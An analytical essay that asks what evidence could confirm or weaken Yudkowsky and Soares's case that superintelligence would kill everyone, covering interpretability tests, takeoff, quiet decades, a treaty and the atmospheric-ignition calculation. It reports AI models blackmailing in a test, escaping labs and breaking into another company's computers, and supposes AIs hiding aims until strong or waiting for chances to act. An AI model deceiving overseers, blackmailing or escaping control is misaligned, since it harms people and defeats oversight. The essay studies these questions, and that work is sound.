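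Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for certainty that AI is safe. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* they answer no, and point out that proofs about real machines can mislead. A programmer might prove that no program can alter a protected memory cell, but an attacker could still alter it by rapidly switching neighbouring cells, which disturbs it electrically. They accept justified risks, but they don't say how much evidence short of proof would justify the risk from AI.

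The advocates come closest to a standard when they compare AI with other machines. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* they recall that the builders of Deep Blue could explain every number in the program, and they estimate that researchers understand modern AI less than a thousandth as well. They admit they did not calculate the figure, so nobody could tell when it had risen to a hundredth or a half. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has a similar goal, a precise "MRI" for AI models. He thinks researchers are now on the right track but that AI is advancing faster than they are.

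*Will there be warning shots?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, suggests a more usable standard, which is whether developers can find the cause of a failure and fix it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation beside a leaky coolant line, and the redesigned spacecraft went to the Moon. When an AI misbehaves, its makers instead retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

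The advocates' complaint that nobody understands AI models would be much weaker if companies diagnosed their models' failures for years and the diagnoses kept predicting the next failure correctly. A company could publish each diagnosis, say what it implies about other models, and let independent researchers test the implication. Anthropic made a start when it attributed its models' blackmail in a test mainly to internet text about evil AI and removed the behaviour with training examples quite unlike that test. Advocates can reply that Anthropic identified what in the training data contributed to the behaviour, but not the mechanism inside the model that produced it.

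Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that a theory with many successful predictions can fail under new conditions. *A Closer Look at Before and After* imagines aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's mechanics would have many successful predictions behind them, but they would fail because Newton's laws go wrong near the speed of light. Their only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. A regulator would have to refuse permission because of that drift, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real one would know to do so.

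The story makes a huge amount of good evidence look worthless, but the regulator in it does make a definite demand. Mercury's orbit must be explained first, and Einstein explained it in 1915. Advocates could make a similar demand by naming the oddities in today's models that a good theory would have to explain, such as GPT-4o's spiral-obsessed persona. They have collected plenty of oddities, but they have not said that an explanation would reassure them.

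### If researchers could read a model's aims

Suppose researchers develop a method for reading a model's aims from its internal numbers. In a blind test, one team trains 20 models, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to plant a hidden aim in it. A second team then uses the method to identify the models that have one. Somebody who guessed would get all 20 right about once in a million tries.

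Anthropic ran a small exercise like this in 2025, in which four teams looked for an aim that colleagues had planted in one model. Three teams found it. The fourth could only talk to the model, while the others could also search its training data. Searching the data would help less with an aim that nobody had planted.

A method that passed such tests would refute the advocates' claim that nobody can tell what aims a finished system has. The effect on A1 would depend on the results. If they showed that ordinary models have aims their makers never intended, A1 would be better supported.

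In the earlier example of a quiet AI, which behaves exactly like a safe one until it is strong, twenty good test results left the belief in danger at 44%, and more tests could not lower it. A method that catches nine hidden aims in ten and raises a false alarm for one safe model in twenty could lower the belief further. If it found nothing, the likelihood ratio would be 0.10/0.95, and the belief would fall from 44% to about 8%.

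That assumes the dangerous aim already exists. Bostrom describes an AI that tries to please its sponsor and has no dangerous plan until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If half of the dangerous AIs are like that, a clean reading lowers the belief only to about 31%. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this possibility. They expect an AI's mind to change a good deal on the way to superintelligence, and the AI might also build successors that work differently inside. What researchers learn from the weaker mind applies to the stronger one only if they have the right theory of how minds change, and nobody has tested such a theory.

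Someone who started at 90% and saw one clean reading would fall to about 49% if all dangerous AIs hide their aims from the start, and to 83% if half of them start out honest. So a good method would not refute A2, but it would narrow the dispute over A1 to how often honest AIs become dangerous as they grow. Researchers could study part of that question by building the method on one generation of models and testing it, unchanged, on the next.

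### Whether there would be time to correct it

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI will "probably" cross a threshold and then improve very quickly. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* compares this to nuclear fission. Each neutron in a lump of uranium leads on average to k new ones. If k is 0.99, one neutron gives rise to about 100 in total before the reaction dies out. If k is 1.01, the number of neutrons grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations. A little more uranium is enough to raise k from 0.99 to 1.01. They think something similar happened to our ancestors, whose brains grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

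In the list of answers for Chapter 13, their short reason for rejecting a wait-and-see approach is that nobody knows where such thresholds are. But with uranium, a physicist who measures neutrons can tell that the threshold is near, because the total number of neutrons rises from 10 when k is 0.9 to 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Fermi's team took measurements as they stacked their reactor layer by layer, and worked out in advance which layer would start the chain reaction.

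Whether AI progress runs away would depend on how much each improvement speeds up the next one. People inside the AI companies are best placed to estimate this, and Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its research AI leads. If AI did most of the research for several years and progress did not accelerate, a runaway would look much less likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares say slow progress would do little damage to their case, because it would affect how soon people must act and not whether superintelligence kills them. Their critics disagree. Kraus cannot find their reason for expecting a sharp division between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to be fatal, and suspects they are assuming a sudden jump. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* likewise finds that their case assumes a sharp threshold throughout. If Collier is right that gradual progress would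 give people several chances to correct mistakes, slow progress should lower confidence in A2 at least somewhat, whatever it does to A1.

### If ten years passed quietly

It would count against the advocates if AI became steadily more capable from 2027 to 2036 and no model did anything seriously wrong. Breaking into another company's computers unasked, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, would be an example of serious wrongdoing.

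How much years of good behavior should reassure anyone depends on how patient a dangerous AI would be. Suppose a safe AI always behaves well, and a dangerous one has a 20% chance each year of taking a real opportunity to do harm. If the AI were dangerous, the probability of ten years of good behavior would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so observing them would lower a 50% belief that it is dangerous to about 10%. If four out of five dangerous AIs would instead wait as long as necessary, that probability would be 82%, and the belief would fall only to 45%.

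A dangerous model would find it hard to keep waiting for a better chance to act. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model that waits usually loses its chance to a successor that may not share its aims. Unless dangerous models could count on their successors to share their aims, we should expect some of them to act early and clumsily. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss tests that use staged temptations, because an AI that mistakes a fake weapon for a real one is not smart enough to be the kind that matters. But that objection does not apply to real opportunities, such as access to a company's money or servers. If dozens of models from rival companies behaved well, each with more freedom than the last, that would be fairly strong evidence against the advocates.

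Ten quiet years would therefore count against A1, and even more against A2 if engineers had spent those years finding and fixing small faults. They would not count against Bostrom's story, in which a long good record comes just before the disaster. If the length of tasks that AI can do kept doubling every four months, it would double 30 times in those ten years and grow about a billionfold. A quiet decade would therefore mean either that the trend had broken or that task length does not measure the approach of superintelligence.

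The absence of superintelligence alone would be weaker evidence. In *The Problem*, published in December 2024, MIRI wrote that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. This is one of the few dated expectations MIRI has given, and nobody can check it until the 2040s. Its failure would count against the urgency of a treaty but hardly against A1.

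### If the alarm rang early and governments acted

A4 is about people, so evidence on it can come at any time. Yudkowsky and Soares make their most specific prediction in *The Lemoine Effect*, named after Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's AI was sentient. They write that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early, that everyone else rightly dismisses it, and that the alarm is then hard to raise again, even once the technology justifies it.

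If the advocates are right, the world should react less to each new escape by an AI. In August 2025 they described the world's response to AIs that tried to escape in laboratory tests as more or less a collective shrug. Less than a year later, the Hugging Face breach led to urgent demands in Congress and soon to a proposal for new rules on containment. This single case counts against the predicted tendency but does not disprove it.

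Suppose that in 2027, after a worse incident, the main governments publicly accept that superintelligence would probably be lethal. Within a year they halt large training runs, and inspectors confirm it. A4 would be false, and so would much of the law of continued failure. People who had advised waiting for a clear sign would have been right that one would come. The halt would not count against A1, but it would make A1 harder to test, because if nothing terrible followed, advocates would credit the halt and critics would say that nothing terrible would have happened anyway.

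The advocates have partly prepared for the possibility that a crisis leads to a halt. MIRI writes that the political will for a policy is often missing and then appears suddenly, and lists a crisis or near miss among the things that might produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if a small disaster did lead to a shutdown, it would probably be because people were already starting to worry about superintelligence. That is plausible, and their supplement leaves room for a clear warning. But a campaigner who told ministers in 2026 that no alarm would come in time should admit the mistake, even if they welcome the halt.

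The advocates also expect leaders who grasp the danger to stop. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they doubt that world leaders will come to believe the facts, but think ending the race is realistic if leaders do. The heads of the AI companies have accepted that there is a risk of extinction, yet they continue their work. An advocate can say that these people don't really understand, but if understanding means agreeing to stop, the prediction cannot fail. A fair test would define understanding in advance, for example as a public statement by a head of government that superintelligence could kill everyone. Observers would then see whether that government backed a halt within two years.

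### Whether a treaty would work

The treaty is the easiest part of the position to test. In the July 2026 version of its paper, the MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that the agreement would be enough if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could weaken it.

Under the drafts, an unmonitored site could hold at most sixteen H100 chips, which together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Running without a break, they would pass the monitoring limit of 10²² operations in about a week and the ban at 10²⁴ in two years. But the drafters estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability has been falling threefold each year. After four more years at that rate, a run could reach the ability that 10²⁴ operations gives today with 81 times fewer operations, and the same chips would finish it in nine days.

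The treaty's drafters want to restrict research to slow the decline in the computing power needed to train a capable AI. If the restrictions didn't slow it, inspectors would notice when they tested new models. The limits on computing power would have to fall until they covered home computers, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *Why a research ban?* that a ban would then become onerous and fail sooner.

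Before any treaty exists, governments could test how well inspectors would find hidden chips. A country could hide twenty small clusters of chips on its own territory and invite an allied team to find them. If the team found eighteen, critics who say that no agreement could hold would have to reconsider. If it found three, advocates would have to lower q, the chance that a treaty prevents the catastrophe.

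Evidence about A1 would have to be very strong to change the advocates' policy. MIRI's research leaders put the danger above 90%, but the treaty team argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. Lowering the probability from 90% to 10% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 81. Lowering it to 2.3%, the break-even value in the earlier model if the loss from acting early is 1, takes a ratio of nearly 400. On the more favourable assumption above, ten quiet years provide a ratio of about 9.

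The team also offers reasons for a halt that do not depend on A1, including mass unemployment, war and the concentration of power, and says the world would need time to deal with these even if somebody solved alignment quickly. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the raw power of superintelligence, whether or not it escapes control. These may all be good reasons, but an advocate who switches between them as the evidence changes makes the policy immune to evidence, so advocates should say which reason is enough by itself.

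### What nobody can test, and the bomb that might have burned the air

Nobody can observe beforehand what the first superintelligence will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to making a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country. You could test him first as mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good behaviour there would tell you little about what he would do with an army.

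Scientists have settled a question like this without a trial. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction across the planet. Hans Bethe calculated that this was practically impossible, before the first bomb was tested in July 1945. In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a report for Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the bomb.

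"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. A fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Nobody had good measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses, so the paper assumed a rate far higher than was likely. The calculated losses were still larger at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at more than a hundred billion degrees, which no bomb then planned could produce in enough air to matter. The paper nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

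Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said in 1959 that the scientists would have stopped work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later insisted that there had never been any chance. If Compton's figure is right, his limit was about 30,000 times lower than the 10% risk that MIRI's team finds unacceptable.

Advocates can fairly take from this that the people who wanted to run the experiment did the calculation first. But the calculation worked because physicists knew which two quantities to compare and could put an upper limit on the one they had not measured. Nobody knows what to compare for an AI's aims. There is no known upper limit on how far training can miss what engineers intend, or on how well people could correct the error. So nobody can calculate that superintelligence would be safe, or that it would have a 90% chance of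 being lethal.

Weapons scientists have also got such calculations wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million or so, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. They survived the error and corrected it, but the builders of a superintelligence could not do the same if A2 is true.

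| Claim | Observation | Effect on confidence in the claim | When, and who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods give AI lethal aims (A1) | A method that passes blind tests finds no unintended aims in ordinary models | Lowers it, by less if dangerous AIs often start out honest | Perhaps within a few years; researchers with access to models |
| A1 | The same method finds unintended aims | Raises it | The same |
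| A1 | Companies' diagnoses of failures keep predicting the next failure | Lowers it | Over several years; outsiders, if companies publish |
| Nobody could correct it in time (A2) | AI does most AI research and progress does not accelerate | Lowers it | Within several years; company staff first |
| A1 and A2 | Ten years of more capable AI without serious misbehaviour | Lowers both, by less if dangerous AIs are patient | About 2036; everyone, if companies report incidents |
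| No agreed sign will come in time (A4) | Governments accept the danger and halt development in time | Refutes it, and leaves A1 standing | Any year; everyone |
| Governments should agree on a halt (A7) | Inspectors miss most of the hidden chips in a rehearsal | Lowers it | Within a year or two of a decision to try; governments |
| A7 | Training keeps getting threefold cheaper each year despite limits on research | Lowers it | Only after a treaty starts; its inspectors |
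| The first superintelligence would kill everyone | What it does | Settles the question | Too late to help, if the claim is true |
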